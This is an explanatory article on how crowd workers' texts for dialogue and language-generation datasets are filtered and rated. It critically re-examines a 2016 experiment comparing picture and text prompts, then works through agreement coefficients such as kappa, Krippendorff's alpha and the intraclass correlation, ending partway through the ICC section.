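# Human quality rating of crowdsourced dialogue and language-generation data, and how reliable the ratings are

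## What is rated, and why are people needed after automatic filtering?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people, in speech or writing, often to help with a task such as choosing a restaurant. In the classic design, one component decides what information to give the user next, and a natural language generation (NLG) component puts it into words. The first component passes the second a meaning representation (MR), a short structured record of the content. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) gives the example MR name[The Wrestlers], priceRange[cheap], customerRating[1 of 5], for which a person wrote "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." Many systems also include a label for the purpose of the sentence, such as inform, request or confirm (Vázquez and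 Torres, 2026, *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*).

Developers long wrote the grammars and sentence templates for this component by hand, and according to *The E2E Dataset* (2017) they typically had to redevelop it for every new domain. With statistical methods, a program could instead learn to turn MRs into text from thousands of MRs, each paired with a human-written text. At first, someone also had to mark which words expressed which attribute. Newer methods removed that requirement, so anyone able to write a sentence about a restaurant could produce training data. Researchers turned to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. The E2E dataset, named after "end-to-end" learning, contains 51,426 crowd-written utterances for 6,039 restaurant MRs. Each text counts as one utterance, whether it has one sentence or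 six.

Large language models now do this job with little or no further training, and Vázquez and Torres cite a model-written dataset with fewer omissions and inventions than human-written ones. Developers still pay people to write, but mostly other kinds of text. Training on human-written demonstrations is still the standard first step in fitting a language model to what people want, according to *REALM* (2026), and much of that material comes from crowd workers of uneven skill and attention. For a family of Polish models, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, assembled 47,295 human-written instructions with answers, including more than 3,500 dialogues. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional script writers to compose whole conversations. In other projects, people write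 very little and mainly compare responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people judge which of two model responses was better for each of some 40,000 samples.

Hiring better writers reduces the need for checking but doesn't remove it. Subasic and colleagues commissioned conversations from professionals, and two or three other professionals typically reviewed each one. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes data from expert vendors as costly, slow to arrive and still in need of extensive internal review.

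### From submission to rating

In most such projects, people write the texts, software rejects those that fail a mechanical test (automatic filtering), other people judge the quality of what remains (post-hoc rating), and the developers then keep, repair or discard each item. The rating step is a second round of crowd work. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count both writing and judging texts as annotation, and problems such as fatigue and vague instructions can spoil either.

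Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, set out an early and unusually explicit version of this procedure, which the E2E project later reused with small changes. They were particularly worried that workers could type gibberish and still collect the fee, which was two cents a page. A multiple-choice task can include questions with known answers to catch this, but an open request to describe a restaurant has no answer key, so they used six automatic checks instead.

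Two of them concerned the worker. The platform, CrowdFlower, admitted only people with internet addresses in Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the task's title and instructions asked for native speakers of British or American English. Novikova and colleagues preferred this to a language exam because workers can retake an exam until they pass, and many avoid jobs that require one. But a computer's location doesn't establish its user's native language. CrowdFlower also removed anyone who finished a page, which held a single MR, in under 20 seconds. This stops workers from clicking straight through, but not from typing nonsense and waiting.

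The other four checks were small scripts that examined the text before the worker could submit it:

- The text could contain only letters, numbers and a few punctuation marks. This blocks stray symbols and most pasted computer code, but not misspellings, which turned up in about 7% of the collected utterances.
- The text had to include required elements such as the name of the venue. (The later E2E account lists the other three scripts and omits this one.)
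- A worker could not submit the same utterance several times.
- The text had to reach a minimum length, which depended on the MR.

The length rule was meant to ensure that a text had room for all the content. Its formula is

minimum length = characters in the MR − 10 × number of attributes

where 10 is the average length of an attribute's name together with its two square brackets. Take away the names and brackets, and what remains should roughly equal the length of the values. The Wrestlers MR, written as above, has 62 characters and three attributes, so the minimum is 62 − 30 = 32 characters. The values themselves ("The Wrestlers", "cheap" and "1 of 5") come to only 24. The formula overshoots by eight, partly because it leaves in the commas and spaces between attributes and partly because these attribute names are longer than average.

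A rule this rough rejects some good texts and accepts some bad ones. It rejects "The Wrestlers is cheap but bad.", which conveys more or less the whole MR but has only 31 characters, and accepts the restaurant's name typed three times in a row, which has 41.

Current projects use similar checks. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes an interface for workers on Prolific that does not save a judgement until it meets two requirements for minimum detail. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) offers software that flags workers whose times are two standard deviations from everyone else's, or who choose the same option for every question.

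### What gets past the software

A bad submission can pass all six checks. An invented example for the same MR is "The Wrestlers is expensive place and all the customer loves." Its author lives in Leeds, spent 25 seconds on it and has not sent it before. It contains the right name and only allowed characters, and at 60 characters it is nearly twice the required length. But it gets the price wrong, says all customers love a place rated one out of five, and is not good English.

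Novikova and colleagues report that their scripts rejected 100% of bad submissions in a pilot. Dušek and colleagues later explained that this figure came from manually checking a small number of trial tasks, and "bad" can hardly have covered more than the kinds of failure the scripts were built to detect. When they compared 50 random utterances from the finished E2E dataset with their MRs, 11 left something out and 9 added something. That is 40% of the sample, though with only 50 texts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over a half. The filters caught none of these errors, although many were minor, such as not mentioning that a restaurant is a restaurant, and the project did not penalise workers for skipping an attribute.

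Better software would catch some of these errors. For *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) wrote a script that searches each utterance for phrases expressing each attribute and compares the results with the MR. Such a script would probably catch "expensive" where the MR has "cheap". In a manual check of 200 items, however, the script had misread at least one attribute in 39. Paraphrase is the usual difficulty. When Novikova and colleagues tried a general measure of similarity in meaning, "cheap" and "low price" scored only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a measure may therefore fail to distinguish workers who rephrase the MR, which is desirable in training data, from workers who get it wrong.

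Even a perfect comparison of content would not show whether anyone would express it that way, so Novikova and colleagues used ratings. A rating is a score that a person gives an item on a stated criterion. Raters saw one utterance at a time and scored it on a six-point Likert scale, ordered from low to high, for informativeness (does it provide enough useful information about the venue?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and phrasing (do you like how it is expressed?). A separate question asked whether it was grammatical.

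Samples that score low do not have to be deleted. Subasic and colleagues had weak conversations revised as well as filtered out, and Pęzik and colleagues found many poor samples in the open datasets they adapted but could use them after correction. Where the text does not match its MR, the MR can be changed instead of the text. One E2E worker, given an MR for a riverside coffee shop called Cotto, placed it in the city centre and left out the price. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser's script changed the area in the MR, deleted the price range and kept the worker's sentence. This takes little work because software can do it, but it only fixes the mismatch and does not improve clumsy English.

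### Three uses of ratings, and how reliable each needs them to be

Researchers collect ratings of data for three purposes, and these make very different demands on the scores.

One purpose of rating is to describe a dataset. *TRILOGUE* (2026), a collection of spoken dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh, had eight people rate 600 dialogues, about 5% of the whole, and reports the share rated "good" or "acceptable" in each language. This does not require every individual score to be accurate. Another purpose is to compare ways of collecting data. Novikova and colleagues showed some workers the MR as text and others the same content as pictures, and average ratings were higher with pictures. In *CIRCLED* (2026), five people rated 50 dialogue sessions without knowing their source, and the average overall score was 4.22 for the finished dataset and 3.97 for a version without its quality filter.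 Only the averages matter here too, as long as the stricter raters do not happen to judge more of one group than of the other.

The third purpose is to select single items. Averages no longer help here, because whether an item is kept can depend on only a few judgements. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion in video, had three annotators choose the better description in each of 1,000 pairs and kept the 380 pairs on which they reached a consensus. Wang and colleagues discard a comparison if even one annotator finds neither response valid.

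The same raters can be reliable enough to compare two collection methods but not nearly reliable enough to decide which sentences to delete. Suppose that chance error in a single rating has a standard deviation of one point. If 500 utterances get one rating each, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.04 points (one divided by the square root of 500). For one utterance with three ratings, the figure is 0.58. If the cutoff is 4, an utterance that would average 4.3 across very many raters therefore has roughly a 30% chance of falling below it when only three people rate it.

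Ratings are reliable to the extent that they would come out the same if someone repeated the measurement, usually with other raters. The usual evidence is agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same item the same score. Researchers seldom ask the same people twice; Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report doing so, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. For the other third or so, a dataset that kept only the preferred response would have differed depending on which session it came from. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where the rater had called one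 response "much better".

Reliability differs from validity, which is how well the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity, since annotators may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way or share a flawed assumption. Adding more raters will not correct a shared error, because averaging does not remove it.

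The question on informativeness asks whether an utterance provides enough useful information about the venue, and the sentence about The Wrestlers gives a name, a price level and a customer verdict. Five raters who answered the question as worded might all give it a 5, and do so again a week later. Those scores could be a sound measure of how informative the text seems, but they would be worthless for judging whether it matches its MR. A developer who kept the sentence because of them would be training a system to call cheap restaurants expensive. Most of the annotation managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that high agreement need not mean correct annotations. They still calculated agreement and tried to get it high, because they felt outsiders would not otherwise accept the data as valid.

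## What did an early rating experiment on collected utterances find?

The ratings in the 2016 restaurant project were part of an experiment on how to show workers what to write about. Novikova and colleagues suspected that a written meaning representation (MR) influences the wording of the answer (priming). A worker who reads familyFriendly[yes] will tend to write "family friendly", whereas a worker who sees an icon of a child has to choose their own words. For one restaurant, a worker given a text prompt wrote "Loch Fyne is a family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food." A worker who saw the same content as a picture called the food "low cost Japanese style cuisine" and wrote that the place "caters for everyone, including families with small children."

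The researchers prepared 75 MRs with three, five or eight attributes. The text version listed the attributes in random order. The picture version showed them as icons on a city map, so an icon's position could show the area and nearest landmark. The researchers posted the text prompts online on one weekday morning and the picture prompts on another, with instructions as similar as the two formats allowed.

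Seventy people wrote 744 utterances from text, and 64 people wrote 666 from pictures. Thirteen people did both, so the researchers dropped their 168 picture utterances to keep the groups separate, which left 498 by 51 writers. In a separate job on CrowdFlower, workers scored the utterances for informativeness, naturalness and phrasing, each from 1 to 6.

### The scores

The table gives the averages that Novikova and colleagues report, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the picture average minus the text average.

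| Criterion and number of attributes | Text prompts | Picture prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informativeness, all** | 4.28 (1.54) | 4.51 (1.37) | 0.23 |
| 3 attributes | 4.02 (1.39) | 4.11 (1.32) | 0.09 |
| 5 attributes | 4.31 (1.54) | 4.46 (1.36) | 0.15 |
| 8 attributes | 4.52 (1.65) | 4.98 (1.29) | 0.46 |
| **Naturalness, all** | 4.09 (1.56) | 4.43 (1.35) | 0.34 |
| 3 attributes | 4.13 (1.47) | 4.35 (1.29) | 0.22 |
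| 5 attributes | 4.07 (1.56) | 4.41 (1.36) | 0.34 |
| 8 attributes | 4.07 (1.65) | 4.55 (1.42) | 0.48 |
| **Phrasing, all** | 4.01 (1.69) | 4.40 (1.52) | 0.39 |
| 3 attributes | 4.01 (1.62) | 4.37 (1.47) | 0.36 |
| 5 attributes | 4.04 (1.70) | 4.28 (1.57) | 0.24 |
| 8 attributes | 3.98 (1.75) | 4.53 (1.54) | 0.55 |

Utterances written from pictures had higher average ratings in every row. The researchers tested the overall differences with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the gap between group averages with the variation within groups. If the type of prompt made no difference, a gap as large as the one in informativeness would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, and gaps as large as those in naturalness and phrasing in fewer than one in a thousand.

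Another reassuring result is that informativeness scores rise with the number of attributes, by half a point for text and by almost 0.9 for pictures, so on average the raters did notice how much information an utterance contained. Naturalness scores hardly change with the number of attributes, which is also as it should be, since a longer description isn't necessarily more natural.

The gains from using pictures are small compared with the spread of the scores. The standard deviation for the phrasing of text-prompted utterances was 1.69, close to the 1.71 it would be if all six scores were equally common. The picture advantage is about 0.16 standard deviations for informativeness, 0.23 for naturalness and 0.24 for phrasing, based on the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a random utterance written from a picture has about a 56% chance of being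 rated more natural than a random one written from text, where 50% would mean no difference. A shift of that size may be worth having for a developer who needs thousands of utterances, if it costs nothing, but it hardly helps in guessing which of two sentences is better.

In the abstract, Novikova and colleagues put the gain at "around 0.5 points on a 6-point scale". That figure holds only for the eight-attribute prompts, where the three differences average 0.50. Over all prompts they average 0.32. The researchers also write in the abstract that the benefit of pictures increases as the MR becomes more complex. The averages fit that pattern for informativeness and naturalness, but for phrasing the advantage is smaller at five attributes than at three. When the researchers tested whether the advantage varied with the number of attributes, the result was not significant on any of the three criteria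 (p = 0.17, 0.48 and 0.43). A pattern like this could easily arise by chance if pictures helped equally regardless of the number of attributes. The experiment therefore does not establish that the benefit grows with complexity, though it may, since detecting a difference between differences takes far more data than detecting a single difference.

### Were the pictures responsible?

The experiment recruited the picture and text writers on different days, from whoever was looking for work. If the picture day attracted better writers, the scores would differ in the same way. Randomly assigning people to pictures or text would have made this unlikely, but the experiment did not do so. It also removed the picture utterances of the 13 people who took part twice but kept their text utterances. If those people wrote worse than average, this alone would have widened the gap.

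A few people could have a large effect on the average ratings, since each was allowed to write for up to 20 MRs. Five weak writers with 20 utterances each, scoring 2.5 points below everyone else, would lower the text group's average by a third of a point, which is the whole difference in naturalness. The published figures don't rule this out. Scores are somewhat more spread out in the text group than in the picture group, which could be due to a few very poor contributors or to other causes.

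The ANOVA takes no account of this possibility because it treats all 1,242 utterances as independent. Ten sentences by one person are weaker evidence about a type of prompt than ten sentences by ten people. A standard approximation for how much the uncertainty grows is

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of utterances per writer, here about 10, and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between writers. Novikova and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.1, the variance would nearly double, the margin of error would grow by about 40%, and the difference in informativeness would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The differences in naturalness and phrasing are sturdier and would remain significant until ρ reached about a third.

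Lasting differences in how strictly people score (rater severity) create the same problem if the stricter raters happened to see more text-prompted utterances. Correcting for this requires knowing who rated each utterance.

The averages also assume that the step from 1 to 2 on the scale is as large as the step from 5 to 6, though the scale guarantees only an order. Novikova and colleagues cited methodologists who consider averaging perfectly acceptable for Likert scales, in a debate they described as more than 50 years old. The debate continues, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on research into how people use computers, argues that averages of ordered categories have no meaningful interpretation.

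Rieser, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 experiment, later argued against the practice. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) recommend a model in which raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and the scores 1 to 6 cover unequal ranges of that scale. The model estimates the boundaries between scores from the data and allows for strict or generous raters and unusually good or bad items. In simulated experiments where two systems really did differ, their model detected the difference about as often with 50 items per system as a conventional model did with 100.

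This criticism is that conventional analyses miss real differences, so it gives little reason to doubt that the picture group scored higher. It does make the gain of 0.34 points less exact than it looks, because a third of a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as it does in the middle.

### Naturalness and phrasing

The scores for naturalness and phrasing had a correlation of 0.84 out of a maximum of 1, so they share about 70% of their variance (0.84 squared). Novikova and colleagues concluded that raters treat the concepts as very similar though not identical. The gains in naturalness and phrasing in the experiment's main result are therefore largely the same finding.

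Part of the correlation comes from the questions themselves, since a sentence with broken grammar fails both. But 0.84 is very high for crowd ratings. If half the variance in each score were chance error, independent between the two questions, the correlation could not exceed 0.5, even if naturalness and phrasing were the same quality. So either the scores contained little chance error, or the errors on the two questions were correlated. Correlated errors would arise if a rater formed one impression of the utterance and used it to answer both questions, which is known as the halo effect. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish a halo effect from a real connection between the two qualities.

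The separate question about grammar might have helped to distinguish correctness from taste, but Novikova and colleagues report no results for it.

### Writers as judges of their own work

Paying a second group of people to read every utterance is expensive, so Novikova and colleagues had the writers judge their own utterances as "higher than average", "average" or "lower than average" on the same three criteria. They sorted the independent raters' scores under the same labels and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Kappa was 0.014 for informativeness, 0.007 for phrasing and −0.007 for naturalness, none of which differs significantly from zero.

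Taken at face value, the results show that writers' opinions of their own utterances did not predict what readers would think of them. However, the comparison was hard for the writers because they had to judge their work against an average they had never seen. The raters used a six-point scale that did not mention an average, and Novikova and colleagues do not state which of the six scores they counted as "higher than average".

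More seriously, there is nothing to compare the kappas with, because Novikova and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed with one another. Self-rating failed badly if two independent raters of the same utterance would have reached a kappa of 0.5, but if they too would have reached only 0.05, the writers were hardly worse at rating than anyone else. The paper also does not report how many raters scored each utterance.

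An earlier experiment, reported in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012), compared writers' ratings of their own work with an expert's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reviewed six products they owned. One group assessed each of their own reviews with a checklist of ten features and an overall score from 1 to 9, and an expert who did not know which group a review came from used the same form. The writers gave their reviews an average score of 7.9, while the expert gave them 6.1. The writers also credited themselves with about three more of the ten features than the expert did, so concrete criteria did not prevent inflated scores.

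The writers did less badly at ordering the reviews from worst to best. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the expert's (1 would be an identical order). The combined scores of other crowd workers, with up to five judgements per review, reached 0.28, and a professional copy editor's scores reached 0.39. These figures come from different sets of reviews, and the 0.20 is uncertain because the self-assessing group had only 20 people. Still, the crowd's advantage over the writers was small. The writers differed mainly in scoring too high. A developer could correct a constant excess by subtracting it, but could not correct a near-random ordering such as the 2016 kappas suggest.

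Self-assessment may also improve the writing. The expert's ratings averaged 6.35 for reviews by people who assessed themselves and 5.69 for reviews by people who got no feedback, and the self-assessing writers improved by about a quarter of a point with each review. But only 20 of the 67 people who entered the self-assessment group remained in the analysis, compared with 49 of 67 in the group without feedback. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that poor writers may have left when they realised that the task involved assessment. If so, their departure explains some of the apparent improvement.

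Writers may also judge averages adequately even when they misjudge single texts. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of a writing assistant based on a language model, people preferred the documents they had written with the assistant to those written with a simpler tool, and outside raters also scored them higher on average. Novikova and colleagues did not intend their self-ratings for such a comparison and used only the independent scores to compare text with pictures.

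How much a writer's opinion should count also depends on the quality being rated. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' emotion labels with those of the people who wrote the texts. The labels differed considerably, and the study treats the writers as the authority on what they felt. But writers have no private knowledge that settles whether a sentence sounds natural, and those with limited English may be less likely than other readers to notice the mistakes that result from it.

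### The similarity score as a referee

To decide whether the writers or the independent raters were more reliable, Novikova and colleagues compared both groups' ratings with a computed similarity score. They corrected the spelling of each utterance, then measured its similarity to its MR with the program that had scored "cheap" and "low price" at only 0.36. The program uses a dictionary of related terms and data on how often words occur in similar contexts. An utterance that covers more of the MR should score higher, and raters should find it more informative.

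Novikova and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 1 to 6 and labelled anything above 4 "higher than average", anything below 3 "lower than average" and the rest "average". The writers' labels for informativeness matched the program's in 31.1% of cases, while the independent raters' labels matched the program's in 60.3%. Among utterances with good similarity scores, the figures were 32.1% and 75.1%. The researchers concluded that self-evaluation was less reliable and based the rest of their analysis on the independent ratings.

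These percentages are not corrected for chance, so 60.3% is much less impressive than it seems next to 31.1%. The program placed 53% of the utterances in its top category. Anyone who labelled every utterance "higher than average" without reading it would have matched the program 53% of the time, only about seven percentage points less than the raters did. The raters still did better than chance, since labels unrelated to the program's cannot be expected to match more than 53% of the time.

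The writers' figure is about the 33% they would have achieved by picking one of the three labels at random, which fits the kappas near zero. It also suggests that these writers, unlike those in the product-review experiment, did not habitually overrate themselves. If "good" similarity means the program's top category, they called only about a third of those utterances better than average. It is impossible to say whether they were modest, careless or puzzled by the question.

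A more basic problem with the similarity score is that copied wording raises it, and text prompts encourage copying. Utterances written from text averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, and those written from pictures averaged 0.62. By this measure, the utterances written from text covered the content clearly better, yet raters found those written from pictures more informative.

Novikova and colleagues attribute the lower score to more varied wording, which would make it a fault of the measure. But omissions also lower the score, and there is evidence that picture prompts led to them. In their later account of the project, Dušek and colleagues write that pictures tend to introduce more noise, and in particular that workers left out facts that are hard to draw, such as the type of venue. For MRs with eight attributes, utterances written from pictures were 16% shorter on average (122 characters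 compared with 145), though some of that may be tighter phrasing. Raters could not have told tighter phrasing from omissions unless they saw the MR, and the published description of their task mentions only the utterance.

The experiment's two main arguments undermine each other. If the similarity score is a poor measure of informativeness, the raters' agreement with it is weak evidence that they were reliable. If it is a good measure, the raters preferred the group of texts that conveyed less. Pictures may well yield both fresher wording and more missing information. Similarly, *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) reports that an earlier project using drawings as prompts obtained varied paraphrases that did not have exactly the same meaning.

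When the researchers later collected the much larger E2E dataset, they used pictures for only 20% of it, to limit noise and because the pictures were expensive to make. Their 2017 announcement, *The E2E Dataset*, had described the data simply as collected with pictures, and cited the higher ratings as the reason. In *How Would You Say It?*, another team (Ravichander, Manzini and colleagues, 2017) combined text and images in the same prompt to elicit more varied wording.

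### Can the released data settle the question of reliability?

The dataset is public, but the missing agreement figures cannot be calculated from the fields that Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) document in its repository, *INLG_16_submission*. For each utterance, these fields include the MR, the text, the type of prompt, the similarity score, the writer's own three judgements and a single crowd score per criterion, with no identifier for the rater. The ANOVA is consistent with this, because its 1,236 degrees of freedom are the 1,242 utterances minus six groups (two types of prompt times three lengths), which means that each utterance entered the analysis once.

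That one number could be one person's judgement or a combination of several. Either way, we cannot calculate agreement among raters from it, because that requires at least two separate scores for some of the items. We also cannot tell how much of the large standard deviations comes from real differences between utterances, from some raters being harsher than others, or from chance.

The documented fields do not identify the writers either, so readers can only guess at the effect of a few prolific or weak contributors. The repository does list each writer's country, region and city. Grouping utterances by city could roughly substitute for grouping them by writer, but it would merge writers who live in the same city.

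Several of the other doubts can be checked. An ordinal model could be fitted using only the scores and the type of prompt. The match between the raters and the similarity score could be corrected for chance, and would be more informative if calculated separately for each type of prompt. Everyone in the text group had words to copy, so a clear relationship between similarity and rated informativeness within that group would be better evidence that the raters are reliable than the overall 60.3%. It would also be simple to check whether the writers' own judgements, averaged over each group, favour pictures as the crowd's do.

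The omission was common at the time and for some years afterwards. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed experiments with human raters in papers from a major 2019 conference on language processing. The number of ratings per item was the detail most often missing, absent from 34% of the experiments.

Novikova's later work was better documented. Novikova, Dusek and colleagues (2017) studied automatic quality measures and, in *EMNLP 17 submission*, released the separate scores that three crowd workers gave each computer-written text. *RankME* (2018), which compares rating methods, also uses three independent raters for every text. With three scores for each text, anyone can calculate how closely the raters agreed.

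## How is agreement between raters calculated?

Suppose that three raters, A, B and C, score four utterances for naturalness on a six-point scale, with these invented results:

| Utterance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

If rater B always scores utterances one point lower than rater A, and rater C always scores them one point higher than A, the three never give an utterance the same score, but they rank the utterances in the same order. Depending on the coefficient, their agreement ranges from worse than chance to perfect. Researchers use all of these coefficients and often call them all "agreement".

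### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. For A and B it is 0 out of 4. When there are only a few categories, the figure can be high even if neither rater looks at the items. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of two people asked to judge whether a picture shows a guitar, who each roll a die instead and answer yes only on a six. They agree 72% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6).

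Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement as a proportion, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The top line is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance. To find Pe, take each possible score s, multiply the share of items to which A gave it by the share to which B gave it, and add up the results:

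Pe = Σ pA(s) × pB(s)

A used the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 once each, and B used 1, 2, 3 and 4 once each. They share three scores, so Pe = 3 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.19, and κ = (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = −0.23. Kappa is negative because A and B match less often than they would if each had shuffled their own scores at random.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how we assume raters would label at random, and there are several possible assumptions. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares three of them on a small example. Two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70. One labels 30 of the 100 as statements and the other labels 40. Cohen's kappa uses each person's own proportions, which gives an expected agreement of 0.54 and a kappa of 0.348. Scott's pi, a slightly older coefficient, assumes that both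 people label at random with the same average proportions, here 35% statements, and comes to 0.341. A coefficient called S assumes that all categories are equally likely and comes to 0.40.

Kappa is usually close to pi but never lower, because raters who use the labels at different rates should agree less often by chance, and kappa accounts for this.

### Partial credit on an ordered scale

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 6, which wastes most of the information in a Likert scale. Weighted kappa replaces matches and mismatches with a penalty that grows with the distance between two scores:

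weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average expected penalty)

For scores a and b, the penalty is |a − b| with linear weights and (a − b)² with quadratic weights. The observed average is the mean penalty over the pairs of scores that the two raters gave to the same items. The expected average is the mean penalty over all pairs made of one score from each rater. With a penalty of 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, the formula gives plain kappa.

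A and B are one point apart on every utterance, so the observed penalty is 1 with either linear or quadratic weights. Across the 16 possible pairings of their scores, the average penalty is 1.5 with linear weights and 3.5 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71 with quadratic weights.

Some papers express the same idea as credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), which concerns the classification of data handled by software, uses quadratic weights in this form:

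credit = 1 − ((a − b) / (highest score − lowest score))²

On a six-point scale, quadratic weights give a credit of 0.96 to ratings one point apart and 0.84 to ratings two points apart. *ragR* (2026), a software package for assessing generated answers, uses linear weights, which give 0.8 and 0.6 for the same gaps. Either choice is acceptable, but a weighted kappa is hard to interpret if a paper does not name the weights. Both schemes also assume that the steps on the scale are equally large, which Howcroft and Rieser criticised as an assumption in the analysis of average ratings.

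### More raters and missing ratings

Crowd projects usually collect three or more ratings per utterance, and the people who rate one utterance are often not the people who rate the next. Fleiss' kappa handles this by counting pairs of raters who agree. For an item i that m people rated, the share of agreeing pairs is

Pi = Σ nis(nis − 1) / (m(m − 1))

where nis is the number of people who gave item i the score s, and the sum runs over all scores. If two of three raters choose 4 and the third chooses 5, one of the three possible pairs agrees and Pi is 1/3. Po is the average of Pi over all items. Pe is the sum of the squared shares of each score among all the ratings in the dataset. The formula for kappa itself stays the same.

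In the worked table, no pair agrees, so Po is 0. The twelve ratings are one 1, two 2s, three 3s, three 4s, two 5s and one 6. Pe is therefore (1 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 144 = 0.19, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.24.

Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of times each item received each score, so it does not matter who gave which score. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) notes that different people may rate different items as long as every item gets the same number of ratings. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, because it pools all raters' scores to estimate chance agreement.

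Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the scores, which makes it a poor choice for Likert ratings, though researchers still use it for them. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers on language generation that included human evaluation. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and nine of those used a measure that did not suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa for scores on an interval scale.

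Krippendorff's alpha allows both ordered scores and unequal numbers of ratings. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. The researcher decides how to measure disagreement between two scores:

- **Nominal:** 0 if the scores match and 1 if they do not.
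- **Interval:** the squared difference between the scores.
- **Ordinal:** the squared distance in rank, which depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores. To find the distance, count all ratings from the lower score to the higher one, then subtract half of those at the two end points.

Interval alpha uses the squared differences between ratings. The three pairs of ratings for each utterance differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so the observed disagreement (Do), the average of their squares, is 2. The average squared difference across all 66 possible pairs of the twelve ratings is 4.18, so α = 1 − 2/4.18 = 0.52. Nominal alpha for the same ratings is −0.14.

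Ordinal alpha is 0.54. It doesn't assume equal steps between scores, but it makes the size of each step depend on how often raters used the scores. In this table, the distance from 1 to 2 is 1.5 and the distance from 3 to 4 is 3, only because 3s and 4s are more common. The distances would change if the same raters scored a weaker batch of utterances.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to calculate alpha when some ratings are missing. In its example, four people judge 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible judgements are missing. One item has only one judgement, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. For the other items, the formula divides the weight of each pair of ratings by the number of other ratings the item received, so that every rating counts once regardless of how many others it is compared with. Alpha for the same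 data is 0.743 when the ratings are treated as nominal, 0.815 as ordinal and 0.849 as interval, so a report of alpha needs to state which type was used, just as a report of weighted kappa needs to state the weights.

Nominal alpha for two raters differs from Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these coefficients, describes them as mathematically equivalent. Alpha pools the two raters' scores, as Scott's pi does, and never pairs a rating with itself, which matters in small samples. For A and B alone, nominal alpha is −0.12 and Cohen's kappa is −0.23.

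### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) treats ratings as measurements and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive its main forms from a simple model in which each score is a sum of four parts:

score = μ + r + c + v

Here μ is the overall average, r is how far the utterance's true quality lies above or below it, c is the rater's severity or generosity, and v is everything else, including slips and personal reactions to a particular utterance. If σ²r, σ²c and σ²v are the variances of the last three parts, then

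agreement ICC = σ²r / (σ²r + σ²c + σ²v)

consistency ICC = σ²r / (σ²r + σ²v)

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) leaves differences in rater severity out of the error. A one-way ICC is for data in which a different set of people rated each utterance. It has no separate term for severity, so those differences count as chance error.

These variances are unknown, but an analysis of variance can estimate them. With n utterances and k raters, it produces four quantities called mean squares:

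- MSB, between utterances: k times the variance of the utterance averages. In the table the averages are 2, 3, 4 and 5, so MSB = 3 × 1.67 = 5.
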